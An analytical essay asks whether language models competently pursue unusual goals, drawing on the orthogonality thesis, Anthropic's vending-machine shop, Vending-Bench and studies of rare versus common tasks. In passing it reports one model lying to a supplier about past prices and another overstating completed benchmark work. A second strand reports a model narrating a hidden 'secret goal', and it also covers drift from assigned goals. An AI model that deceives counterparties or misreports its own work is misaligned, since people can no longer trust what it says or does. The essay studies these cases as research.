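# Can language models competently pursue goals that human text hardly describes?

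## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. People can put almost any objective into words and give it to such a program, which will usually reply as though it had adopted it. Researchers disagree about how well the program then pursues the objective. Some hold that a capable model can apply its skill to any goal it understands. Others expect good work only where people have already described in writing what good work looks like, and imitation elsewhere. A third group thinks that skill at unfamiliar goals comes from later training in which developers reward a model for its results.

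Suppose someone gives a model three jobs: run a shop for profit, make as many paperclips as possible, and win a game invented this morning. People have written extensively about running shops, including how to haggle with a wholesaler. They have also written a good deal about maximising paperclips, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a machine that turns everything into paperclips the standard example of great intelligence serving a worthless aim. But that writing is mostly argument and fiction, with almost no record of anyone trying to maximise paperclips and getting better at it. Nobody has written about the new game yet.

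Profit is a human-typical goal, one that people often pursue and write about. Maximising paperclips is an unprecedented goal, because human text contains few or no examples of anyone pursuing it skilfully, even if it mentions the goal often. The game is harder to classify, since wanting to win is a very common human goal and only the game is new.

### From predicting text to acting

*The persona selection model*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes how developers build such systems. In the first stage, pre-training, they show the program the opening of a document, such as a book, a piece of code or a web forum conversation, and train it to predict what comes next. The program learns about the world because that knowledge improves its predictions. A program with some grasp of chess will predict the next move in a printed game better than one without it, and a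 program with some grasp of bargaining will better predict a wholesaler's reply to a low offer. But pre-training rewards the program only for matching what the writer wrote, not for winning the game or getting the discount.

A prompt is the text a model receives before it starts to write. In a chat product, the user's request is one turn of a dialogue, and the model writes the next turn as a character called the Assistant. According to Anthropic, the model does this by predicting what the character would say. Post-training, the second stage of training, makes knowledgeable and helpful replies more likely and ineffective or harmful ones less likely.

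A language model can be given a goal in its prompt. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a small real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its prompt stated that it owned a vending machine, that its task was to generate profits, and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Replacing "profits" with "paperclips" would give the model a different goal without changing the program or its weights, the internal numbers set by training. By contrast, a system trained to maximise the score in one video game would normally need new training before it could pursue a different goal.

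A language model by itself only writes text. It becomes a language model agent when someone runs it in a loop where it receives information about a situation, chooses an action and receives the result. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. In the office shop, the harness passed customers' messages to the model, which could respond by searching the web, emailing a supplier or changing a price in the checkout system. The harness then carried out the action and returned the result. The model also had a tool for keeping notes, because a month of trading produces more text than a model can take in at once.

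Usage of "harness" varies a little. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses the word only for the loop and calls the prompt and tool descriptions scaffolding. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses it for all the software around the model that supplies context, runs tools and tracks the state of the work. The wider sense is more useful for reading experiments, because any part of that software can change the result.

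The shop lost money in its first phase. According to Anthropic's second report on *Project Vend* (2025), the company brought in newer models and rebuilt the tools for the second phase. The agent could now always see what it had paid for an item, and its instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative margin largely disappeared, but because the model and the harness changed together, nobody can tell how much each contributed. The same problem arises with stranger goals. A model may fail because its harness hides something it needs, or succeed because the designers built the hard part into a tool, such as a route-finder for a video game.

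### What exactly is missing from the text

"Unfamiliar" can describe three different parts of a task. The final goal, which the agent is supposed to pursue for its own sake, may be odd. The environment may be new, so that the agent doesn't know what its actions do. Or the means may be new, that is, the intermediate skills and steps needed to reach the goal. A task can easily be unfamiliar in one of these ways but not the others.

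| Task | Final goal | Environment | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a vending machine for profit | Familiar | Familiar | Familiar |
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Odd | Familiar | Ordinary: buy wire, set prices, expand production |
| Win an invented puzzle game | Ordinary wish to win | New | Unknown until the player explores |
| Play chess in order to lose | Reversed | Known | Partly known: ordinary chess knowledge, turned around |

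People most often misjudge the paperclip row. A firm that wanted paperclips would operate much as other manufacturers do, even though its goal seems completely alien. A model could therefore pursue this goal well by drawing on ordinary business writing, and its success would be weak evidence that it could pursue goals whose means are also strange.

The puzzle game has the opposite profile. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of invented games, the agent gets no instructions and has to discover even what counts as winning. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes the agent as seeing grids of coloured cells and a list of available inputs, without being told what the objects represent. An agent that fails there may just be slow to learn new environments, and it might fail just as badly if the goal were to make money. To test whether an unusual goal hurts performance, an experimenter has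 to change the goal and keep the environment the same. Losing at chess comes close to this, because the board and rules stay the same while the goal is reversed. But the skills required also change somewhat. Chess books teach readers to avoid blunders, and much less has been written about the separate skill of forcing an unwilling opponent to win.

### Effective pursuit and caricature

An agent pursues a goal effectively when its actions improve the outcome, by the goal's own measure, against some baseline. The choice of baseline can change the verdict. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates the shop, and the company also worked on Anthropic's real one. A model starts with $500 and has one simulated year, and its prompt states that only the final bank balance counts. The machine costs $2 a day, so a model that did nothing would run out of money in 250 days. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which leads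 the table, ends the year with $15,515 on average, which is plainly effective compared with doing nothing. Andon Labs also estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000, a figure that Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* repeats. Astra reaches about a quarter of that, though the fraction is only a rough guide because the human figure is an estimate.

Judging competence "by the goal's own measure" means setting aside whether an observer approves of the conduct and whether it looks single-minded. When the goal is profit, the measure is the bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had really paid, cut them by about a fifth, and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Although one might expect such ruthlessness from a machine that cares only about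 profit, Opus 5.5 averaged $9,235, while GPT-6 Astra, which according to Andon Labs never lied, made over $6,000 more.

Caricature is output that sounds like it comes from an agent with the stated goal but does little to advance that goal. One example comes from the second phase of Anthropic's shop, when the company gave the shopkeeping agent a manager. The manager was another instance of the same underlying model, called Seymour Cash, with the title of CEO. Cash set revenue targets and wrote messages such as "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." It also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, so the role had some practical effect. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and Anthropic concluded that the shop may have begun to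 make money despite its CEO.

Profit is a very typical human goal, yet the caricature still appeared. Anthropic suspects that training for helpfulness caused it, because the agents treated customers the way a friend who wants to be nice would. So if a model talks grandly about paperclips but makes few, the strangeness of the goal is only one possible explanation. A fair test needs to compare the result with how the same model, in the same harness, pursues an ordinary goal.

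Fluent talk about a goal is poor evidence of competence at it, because pre-training teaches talk most directly. A model trained on many business plans and many stories about obsessive machines can write a plan for an obsessive machine without being able to carry it out. In *PaperclipGPT-4*, a user told the older model GPT-4 that its only goal was to maximise paperclip production, and it immediately answered with a high-level plan. There was no factory and there were no paperclips to count, so the exchange didn't test whether GPT-4 could carry out the plan. *Can Current LLMs Be Trusted To Produce Paperclips Safely?* at least connects a model to a paperclip game that keeps score.

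A model can even state a goal that nothing else in the system supports. *What secret goals does Claude think it has?* recounts how Anthropic's researchers wrote the start of a reply for Claude Opus 4, about hiding its "secret goal of", and let the model continue. It wrote "making paperclips" and went on to reason about keeping this from the user. Anthropic thinks it extremely implausible that training had given Claude any such goal. The company's explanation, which the same source quotes, is that the model picked a plausible secret for an AI character from the many such characters in its training text.

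Models' reports of finished work need the same caution. The AI Village project gives several models their own computers and a common goal. In one season, Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed 95 benchmark tests. According to *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants*, it had often done only a small part of the work, such as writing the script for a podcast that it never recorded. In a later season, seven agents had a week to complete as many games as they could. Binksmith counted the wins himself and found none, according to the same source.

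### The orthogonality thesis

The question has a longer history in philosophy, as the orthogonality thesis. Its weak form, which goes back to Bostrom, is that how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means the ability to attain goals, whatever they are, as Dung points out in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* The claim is about what is possible. For example, a highly intelligent mind whose final goal is to make paperclips could exist.

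The strong form adds that the existence of such a mind would involve no difficulty beyond that of computing and achieving its goal. *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, puts this as "the agent is as tractable as the goal". The paperclip maker would need no special quirk or blind spot to keep wanting paperclips, and wanting them would not make it less efficient. Goals that no agent could achieve do not count against the thesis. Arbital's example is the goal of making a certain cryptographic code, computed from the quantum state of the universe, come out as zero as often as possible.

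Prompted models matter to this debate because a text predictor that could be pointed at any goal would show, at its own level of ability, that the same skills can serve different goals. Changing one sentence of its prompt would switch it from pursuing profit to making paperclips. However, a model that makes paperclips because a user told it to may not have making paperclips as a final goal. It resembles the people in a thought experiment from Arbital, in which aliens pay a million dollars for each paperclip and humans easily work out how to produce a lot of them. Arbital argues that an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could be at least as good at making them as the people who do it for pay. If so, a prompted model's results can still show whether the skill carries over from one goal to another, but not what the model wants, if it wants anything.

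Evidence about which goals a model endorses does not show how competently it could pursue them. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) asked models what a superintelligent AI should do if its task is to produce as many paperclips as possible. The researchers could not get the models to choose taking over the world economy, even by claiming that humanity's survival depended on it, and they suggest that this may point to a problem with the thesis. That seems doubtful, because the answers show which conduct a trained Assistant will endorse, and the thesis allows for Assistants with decent values. A multiple-choice question does not measure how many paperclips the same model could make if it did pursue them.

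Even if every current model ran a shop well and a paperclip factory badly, the weak form could still be true, because it requires only that some possible design can do both. Dung argues that a refutation would have to show that certain abilities depend on having certain final goals, either to possess those abilities or to learn them in the first place. The strong form is easier to challenge. If a model did worse at making paperclips than at making a profit when the two jobs were equally hard, the goal itself would be adding difficulty, at least for minds built by predicting human text.

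## The case that a capable model can pursue any goal it can be told

The argument that intelligence can serve any goal predates capable language models. Bostrom (2012) called this the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he thinks a search for good plans can serve any purpose. His examples are deliberately pointless, such as a machine that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his own future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. This man would happily schedule painful surgery for a Tuesday, and he could be very good at arranging it. Parfit thought the preference irrational, but Bostrom takes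 no side on that, because the man could still be a superb planner.

In an example on Arbital by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, aliens pay humans a fortune for every paperclip they make. The workers have to predict how many paperclips a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) would produce, and find a policy that produces a lot. Both are questions of fact, so someone who finds paperclips ridiculous can answer them as well as someone who adores them. The workers would also keep growing food, since starving people can't make paperclips. *Orthogonality*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the example to tiny titanium cubes. It argues that if one mind can work out how to make cubes for pay, another mind could exist that acts on the same calculations directly, without being paid.

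Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, comes closest to describing a language model agent. He imagines an oracle, a machine that accurately answers questions about the results of possible actions. He then attaches it to a less capable system with some goal G, which asks the oracle about each option and picks the one that best serves G. Together they make a superintelligent agent with goal G, even though the oracle does not have that goal itself. Anyone who rejects the thesis therefore has to believe that nobody could build such an oracle.

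Armstrong also observes that people do far stranger things for pay, or at gunpoint, than they would do for their own sake, such as pushing buttons in set sequences or putting sharks into tanks. A prompted model only needs to pursue a goal in this way, without valuing it for its own sake. Another of his thought experiments seems even closer to prompting. Suppose a moral machine agreed to work towards some goal for one day in return for a reward afterwards. Its owners could switch it off that evening, withhold the reward, and start a fresh copy the next morning. Each copy would work competently for a day towards a goal it never really held.

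### From oracles to language models

A model that has read a large share of what people have written about causes and effects is a rough and fallible oracle. If so, the argument for language models runs like this:

1. The model understands the statement of the goal.
2. It can predict which actions lead to which outcomes.
3. It can rank actions by how well their outcomes serve the stated goal.
4. Therefore, a loop that keeps asking the model for the best action and carries it out will pursue that goal.

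In symbols, the agent picks the action

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here *A* is the set of actions under consideration, *P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and *U(o)* is the score of that outcome under the goal. For a paperclip maker, *U* is the number of paperclips. Replacing profit with paperclips changes *U* but not *P*, which contains all the agent's knowledge of the world. A language model writes its next action as text without literally computing this sum, but the claim is that its choices come close to those that maximize the sum.

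The first premise is the easiest to grant, because "as many paperclips as possible" is plain English. Some goals, though, need concepts that a mind may lack. A commenter on the LessWrong post *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* thinks this refutes the orthogonality thesis, since a world-model can be too simple to represent some goals. Bostrom had already allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations. Experimenters can also leave the goal unstated and give the model only a numeric reward, so that it has to work out from its scores what is being rewarded.

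Predicting outcomes is harder. Pre-training teaches a model what people write about actions, which often but not always matches what the actions do. Games invented for a test are the hardest check of whether a model can predict outcomes, because nobody has written down what the buttons do, whereas the web is full of guides to Pokémon and Minecraft. Experimenters can also rename the pieces of a familiar game or change a rule, then check whether the model's predictions follow the rules it was given or what people usually write about the game.

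Playing chess to lose tests the ranking, because the player has to prefer the outcomes that chess books treat as disasters.

The formula also assumes that the set of actions *A* is given. A harness can list the buttons in a video game, but nobody can list every email that a shopkeeper might send. The model has to propose candidates itself, and it may draw them from what people in its training text usually did. If it never proposes a good plan, it can't choose that plan, even if it ranks the candidates perfectly.

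Paperclip simulations mostly test the argument's conclusion, since the goal is clear and the means are ordinary business. If an agent can say which purchase would yield the most paperclips and then buys something else, the failure is in the loop that turns its knowledge into action. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) looked for that kind of failure in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*. They used subtasks to estimate what each model could do, then measured how far it used those abilities on tasks that required gathering information, mental effort and carrying out a plan. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most did not use their abilities fully.

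A loop can also start well and later drift from its goal. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), researchers gave agents a goal in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede everything else), then exposed them to pressure towards competing objectives. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) in the hardest setting. But every agent drifted to some degree, and those that drifted more also tended to fall further into simple pattern-matching as the text grew longer. Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so the size of these gaps is a poor guide to current systems. Still, the results give a reason to doubt the conclusion even if one accepts all three premises.

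### A strange goal made of ordinary parts

Suppose someone tells an agent to store as many different strings of letters as possible on public servers, counting only strings whose length is a prime number. Presumably nobody has ever wanted this. Yet people have often written about how to earn money, rent machines and write a short program, and the agent could start with that knowledge.

The new part is small enough to work through. With 26 letters there are 676 strings of length two, 17,576 of length three and about 11.9 million of length five. The agent skips length four because four isn't prime. There are about 8 billion strings of length seven. At one byte per letter, all of these strings take up about 56 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The next prime is 11, and storing every string of that length would take some 40 million gigabytes. From here on, each extra string takes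 11 bytes, so the agent's score depends almost entirely on how much storage it can pay for.

At that point the strange goal has become the problem of buying storage cheaply, which every company with a website already faces. Only the scoring rule is new. Bostrom has a second thesis that explains why this should happen often. He calls it instrumental convergence: certain intermediate aims, such as getting resources, information or better technology, help with almost any final goal. An agent that is good at those has covered much of the work for a great many goals, including ones that nobody has thought of yet. (Experimenters have looked for such strategies in models told to maximise paperclips.)

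An agent that breaks an unusual goal into familiar tasks brings its weaknesses at those tasks as well as its strengths. If GPT-6 Astra had to fund its strings from the simulated shop in Vending-Bench 2, it would store only about a quarter as many as a strong human might. The shortfall would come from how it runs the shop, not from the prime numbers in its goal. The agent also has to stop earning at some point and spend everything on storage. Most business writing is about keeping a firm going, so it is slightly misleading for this one decision.

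### Where decomposition runs out

The strings are an easy case because an agent can buy them and count them with a short program. Many goals lack one of these advantages. For example, an agent might be told to keep as many lamps lit as possible using a panel of unlabelled switches. It can't buy lit lamps and has no manual, so it has to press switches and see what happens. It can still use general advice, such as changing one thing at a time and keeping notes, but it can't learn from reading that the third switch undoes the first.

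With other goals, an agent has plenty it can do but no way to tell whether it has succeeded. An agent told to write the sentence that people in the year 2300 will find funniest could write thousands of jokes, but it would have no good way to choose among them. Armstrong's claim allows for this limit, since he says that engineers could combine algorithms into an AI with any *easily measurable* goal. In his version of the worker with a gun to its head, the part of the program that makes the threats doesn't have to be clever, but it does have to detect whether the work is succeeding. Without a usable measure, a model is likely to fall back on what good work usually looks like and so produce a caricature of it.

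We can sort these failures by whether people would also fail if the alien paymasters offered them a fortune. People still couldn't reliably write the joke for the year 2300, so a model's failure to write it isn't evidence against the view. But a person with an afternoon and a notebook could probably work out the panel of switches, so a model that couldn't would have a gap in its ability to learn what actions do. Even then, the strangeness of the goal wouldn't be the cause, because the same model would do just as badly if each lit lamp paid it a dollar.

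### Disputes over what the thesis claims

Critics complain that defenders of the orthogonality thesis confuse two claims. One is that almost any goal *could* go with high intelligence. The other is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, so that knowing how intelligent a machine is gives no clue to what it will pursue. The name makes the claims easy to confuse, because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Armstrong's wording does also. He begins with the claim that intelligent agents with more or less any goal can exist, and then turns to a claim he considers weaker, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which a reader could easily take as a claim about how likely different goals are.

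Defenders reply that they only ever meant the first claim. Bostrom notes that a combination can be logically possible without being easy to build, and If Anyone Builds It separates the thesis from any claim about how hard a particular goal is to instil. This answers the charge, but it also limits what the thesis can show about language models. Even if some possible mind could store prime-length strings very well, that is hardly any evidence that a prompted model would. The premises about understanding, prediction and ranking need their own support from experiments.

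A commenter on Arbital objects that if "any goal" means any goal a powerful agent can have, the thesis is true by definition and useless, and if it means more than that, the thesis is implausible. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is literally false, since an agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and one that needs twenty years to check what its goal is won't get much done. But he names these exceptions in advance, and they are narrow. Goals involving paperclips or prime-length strings fall well outside them, so the thesis could still turn out to be wrong about such goals and is not true by definition.

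In the same discussion, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raises a doubt that matters more for language models. Perhaps an agent can't have habits that serve every goal equally well, because its behaviour at some middle level has to reflect the goal it serves. He offers this as one possibility among several, and thinks a small loss of efficiency would be regrettable but far from catastrophic. He and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much loss the thesis allows. Yudkowsky would count it as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, while Christiano had assumed that the gap must shrink towards nothing as systems become more sophisticated. Language models make Christiano's worry more concrete than it was when he wrote, because their middle-level habits, such as how to haggle or when to call a job finished,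 come largely from the writing of people who were pursuing human goals.

Another objection is that some goals may not survive competition. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, grants that a brilliant paperclip maker is possible, but its author doubts that one would survive training and competition. As such a mind learned more physics, it would have to keep translating the human concept of a paperclip into the terms of its new theories. The author expects this continual effort to put it at a disadvantage against agents that value intelligence for its own sake. Defenders of orthogonality answered that they had never thought all goals equally likely to emerge from competition, only that someone who understood intelligence deeply enough could build a mind to pursue any of them.

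Whoever is right about the far future, the difficulty of translating a goal into a new understanding of the world hardly affects a prompted model. A user states the goal in words, the job lasts hours or days, and no one's understanding of physics changes in that time. Selection happens earlier, when developers choose which tasks to train on. Dung leaves open whether training with any reward at all could produce an agent that handles a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some rewards can, that would limit the goals a capable agent acquires through training. A user could still prompt the agent with a different goal, and it would remain unclear how well the agent would pursue it.

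Yudkowsky accepts that some designs can't take on certain goals. His example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, but would be hard to adapt to pursue making diamonds in the outside world. So if every current model failed at an invented goal, a defender of the thesis could blame the models' design. Success at making paperclips, in turn, would show at most that a model can pursue other goals that break down into the same parts.

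One way the thesis could fail is if there were large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by people could have, which Armstrong calls "incompleteness." The matching claim about skill would be that language models, even those good at making a profit, do badly at large categories of goals that a person could manage if paid to pursue them. One lost game wouldn't establish that, but repeated failures across many such goals would be strong evidence for it, at least for the models tested.

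## The case that strange goals get imitation, not pursuit

Pre-training rewards a language model for predicting text, whereas the argument from oracles relies on the model to predict the world. The text a paperclip maximiser would probably write next can differ from a plan that would produce more paperclips. On the sceptical view, a prompted model tends to write the probable text even when its user wanted the plan.

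### A simulator and its characters

The best-known source of this view is *Simulators*, an essay published in September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer janus. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts that people who worried about AI had until then mostly argued over three designs: an agent that pursues a goal on its own, a genie that follows orders, and an oracle that answers questions. According to janus, a model trained only to predict text is a fourth kind of system, a simulator. It is something like a set of physical laws, and the characters in its output are "simulacra" that exist only as long as the text continues them. A character can have a goal, but the simulator would just as readily write a scene in which the character's plan fails.

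This follows from what pre-training rewards. If the villain in a story makes a stupid mistake, a model that predicts the mistake scores better than one that predicts a cleverer move. janus adds that people in the training text rarely pursue their goals optimally, since real people are forgetful, irrational and short of time.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, reach a similar view by treating chatbots as role-playing the character that a prompt describes. They warn that "role-play" is slightly misleading, because an actor studies one part in advance, whereas a model keeps many possible characters open and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions, in which a chatbot says it has thought of an object, answers some questions, and then reveals a teapot. Because the chatbot never settled on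 an object, it may reveal a bucket if the user regenerates that last reply, and the bucket will fit all the earlier answers equally well.

A prompted goal could be just as unsettled. Many people might have written the words of a machine that wants paperclips, and most of them would have been writing fiction. Shanahan and colleagues point out that an AI turning on humans to save itself is a stock character, which a suitable prompt can lead a model to play.

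Neither source concludes that a model will pursue strange goals badly. janus argues almost the opposite, that a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's power. Shanahan and colleagues warn that an agent with an email account can do real harm even if it is only playing a part. The sceptical conclusion follows from their accounts only if we add a premise about which characters the training text makes likely and how skilled they are.

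### Where the skill would get lost

We can write the role-play picture as a formula:

$$P(a \mid g,h)=\sum_{z} P(z \mid g,h)\,P(a \mid z,g,h)$$

Here *a* is the next action, *g* is the goal in the prompt, *h* is the history so far, and *z* is a kind of author or character. The first factor is the probability that such an author wrote the text. The second is the probability that this author would write action *a* next. The equation is true of any probability distribution, however one sorts the authors. The sceptic claims that when people have met a goal mainly in fiction, most of the probability in the first factor goes to writers who portray an agent with that goal, and few of those writers know how to run a factory.

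To illustrate with invented numbers how much this could matter, suppose the model is running a factory, and an action counts as useful if it raises output at a sensible cost.

| Kind of author | Chance that the next action is useful | Weight when the goal is profit | Weight when the goal is paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storyteller | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Essayist on AI risk | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Factory manager | 90% | 80% | 5% |

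With profit as the goal, the chance of a useful action is 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90, or 75%. With paperclips as the goal, it is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90, or 15.5%, even though the model has the same information about factories in both cases.

After each action, Bayes' rule multiplies each author's weight by the chance that this author would have written that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If the paperclip agent starts with a useful action, the manager's weight rises from 5% to 29%, and the chance that the next action is useful rises to 35%. After a second useful action, that chance is 71%. But if the agent opens with a grand speech about its purpose, the manager's weight drops below 1% and the chance of a useful action falls to 12%. On this picture, both caricature and competence reinforce themselves. A harness that began the record with a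 few sensible purchases might get much better results from the same model.

In this example the model can imitate a skilled author but gives that author too little weight. A better prompt could fix that, perhaps by describing a factory manager whose bonus depends on paperclip output. For a game invented this morning, every row of the table might be low because nobody in the training text knows how to play it, and then no choice of character would help. The sceptical view therefore has a weak version, in which the prompt calls up the wrong character, and a strong version, in which no character has the skill.

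The weak version fits raw pre-trained models best. Shanahan and colleagues discuss only these models, and say it is unclear how far the picture holds after reinforcement learning, which changes a model according to how well its outputs score. Post-training also makes current chatbots strongly favor the helpful Assistant character, whatever the user asks for. They can still shift to other characters, as when one model played both the shopkeeper and Seymour Cash in Anthropic's shop.

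### When skill followed frequency

The strong version got its first systematic support in 2023, from tests of whether models' skills extend beyond the tasks that people often write about. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, predicted that a system trained to guess the next word would do worse at rare tasks than at common ones, even if the rare ones were no harder. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of simple tasks, one common on the web and one rare. GPT-4 scored as follows:

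| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a message with shifted letters | Shift of three | 76% | Shift of two | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula to a number | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
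| Translate into a play language | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant | 13% |

The web is full of examples of the common formula because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The ciphers are stronger evidence. GPT-4 got at least half the messages right for shifts of one, three and thirteen, which are the most common on the web. Julius Caesar used three, and people on forums use thirteen to hide spoilers. For each of the other 22 shifts, GPT-4 got fewer than 3% right. Anyone who can count back one or three letters can count back two, so GPT-4 could hardly have been following the general method.

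Sorting provides a control. The researchers estimated that web text contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, mentions of ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order wasn't hard in itself.

GPT-4's mistakes also look like imitation. The researchers gave it the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", with each letter shifted by twelve. GPT-4 decoded this as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." That is good English and bad decoding, a small caricature of the task. McCoy and colleagues explain such errors with Bayes' rule:

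$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right is how well a candidate answer fits the coded message, and the second is how common the answer is as text. Only one answer fits, so the second factor shouldn't matter. But a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly can't rule out all the other candidates, and it tends to choose the one that reads most like ordinary English. Even with the familiar shift of thirteen, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words.

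Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, ran a related comparison with eleven tasks and four models, including GPT-4. They made what they call a counterfactual version of each task by changing one background condition and keeping the reasoning the same. For example, models had to add numbers in base nine, run programs in an imaginary version of Python that counts list items from one, or find chords on a guitar with altered tuning. Another task changed the starting position in chess. A poor score could also mean that the model hadn't understood the new condition, so they added a simple comprehension check for each task. In arithmetic, they asked which number comes next in the new base.

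GPT-4 usually passed the checks but still did much worse on the counterfactual versions. The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds* puts its accuracy at over 95% for ordinary addition and under 20% for addition in base nine. All four models did better in bases eight and sixteen, which programmers use, than in nine and eleven, even though those are closer to ten. Showing GPT-4 up to sixteen worked examples narrowed the gap but did not close it.

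The same experiments contain evidence against pure imitation. The models beat chance on most counterfactual tasks, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered version too. Wu and colleagues therefore describe reasoning and reciting as two ends of a continuum. They also concede that base eleven might be slightly harder than base ten for anyone, because it has an extra digit.

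All of this evidence bears only indirectly on strange goals. The models had an ordinary goal, to give the right answer, and only the procedure was unusual. The results support the strong version of the sceptical view, in which models lack rare skills, but they don't show whether a model would use a skill it does have for a goal that nobody holds. McCoy and colleagues also claim only that rare tasks are *harder* for language models, not impossible. For most tests, they asked for an answer directly, without having the model reason step by step first. Later models reason step by step by default.

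### What reasoning models changed

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. In their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version, o1-preview, and found that most of the gap between common and rare tasks had disappeared. On acronyms, for example, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, compared with 76% and 3% for GPT-4.

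But a gap can't show up when a model gets nearly everything right, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. They gave o1 lists of words that all began with *i*, which forced it to compare later letters, and it was again substantially better at sorting them in alphabetical order than in reverse. With ciphers, o1 did about equally well on shifts of thirteen and twelve when the answer was a likely sentence, but better on thirteen when the answer was less likely. Its accuracy on the cipher task still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

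On the rare versions of the cipher and acronym tasks, o1 also used far more hidden reasoning tokens than on the common versions, even where its accuracy was nearly identical. Its token use hardly differed on the other three pairs. An agent with limited time or tokens might therefore do worse at an unfamiliar task that it could solve with unlimited thinking.

o1-preview is now two years old, and its exact scores say little about current models. The newer evidence is also less direct. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two small models trained with reinforcement learning on problems whose premises contradicted what the models had learned. The larger one, with about 7 billion weights, fell from 74.8% to 41.2%, and the smaller from 64.2% to 36%. The paper blames recitation of memorised knowledge. So reinforcement learning doesn't automatically remove the problem, though models of that size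 are a poor guide to the best ones.

*The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six much stronger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open questions about how the world would differ if some premise changed. All were far from perfect, and they did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others. It is hard to know how much unfamiliarity contributed to these results, because following one change through many interacting causes is difficult even when the subject is well known, and science may have more stable rules.

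In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical items in a row. Every model whose limit they could measure eventually lost count, at a median of 50 items and at most 627. Switching reasoning on left the median limit unchanged across 77 models, though it typically used over 200 times as many tokens. Many of the wrong answers were round numbers, whatever the true count. Similarly, GPT-4 in 2023 counted 29 letters as 30, a number that appears far more often in text. But the two kinds of error may have different causes. Dai and Fan did not test whether common numbers attract wrong answers, and some of their models' answers were exactly 100 too low, which looks more like dropping a hundred during the count than guessing a common number.

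On this evidence, models depend much less on familiar text than they did in 2023, and the clearest remaining signs of this dependence come from tasks hard enough for a model to make mistakes. That matters for agents, because they are likely to make mistakes on long jobs that require unfamiliar methods. There is much less reason to expect trouble with an odd goal whose steps are all easy.

### Why prediction could produce real pursuit

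The best reply to the sceptic is that, although the model is predicting text, it would predict better if it learned a general routine that takes a goal and a situation and works out which steps would help. Training text contains people pursuing an enormous number of goals, in circumstances that never repeat exactly, so a model can't store a separate procedure for each one. Once it has the routine, a user can give it a goal that appears nowhere in the text.

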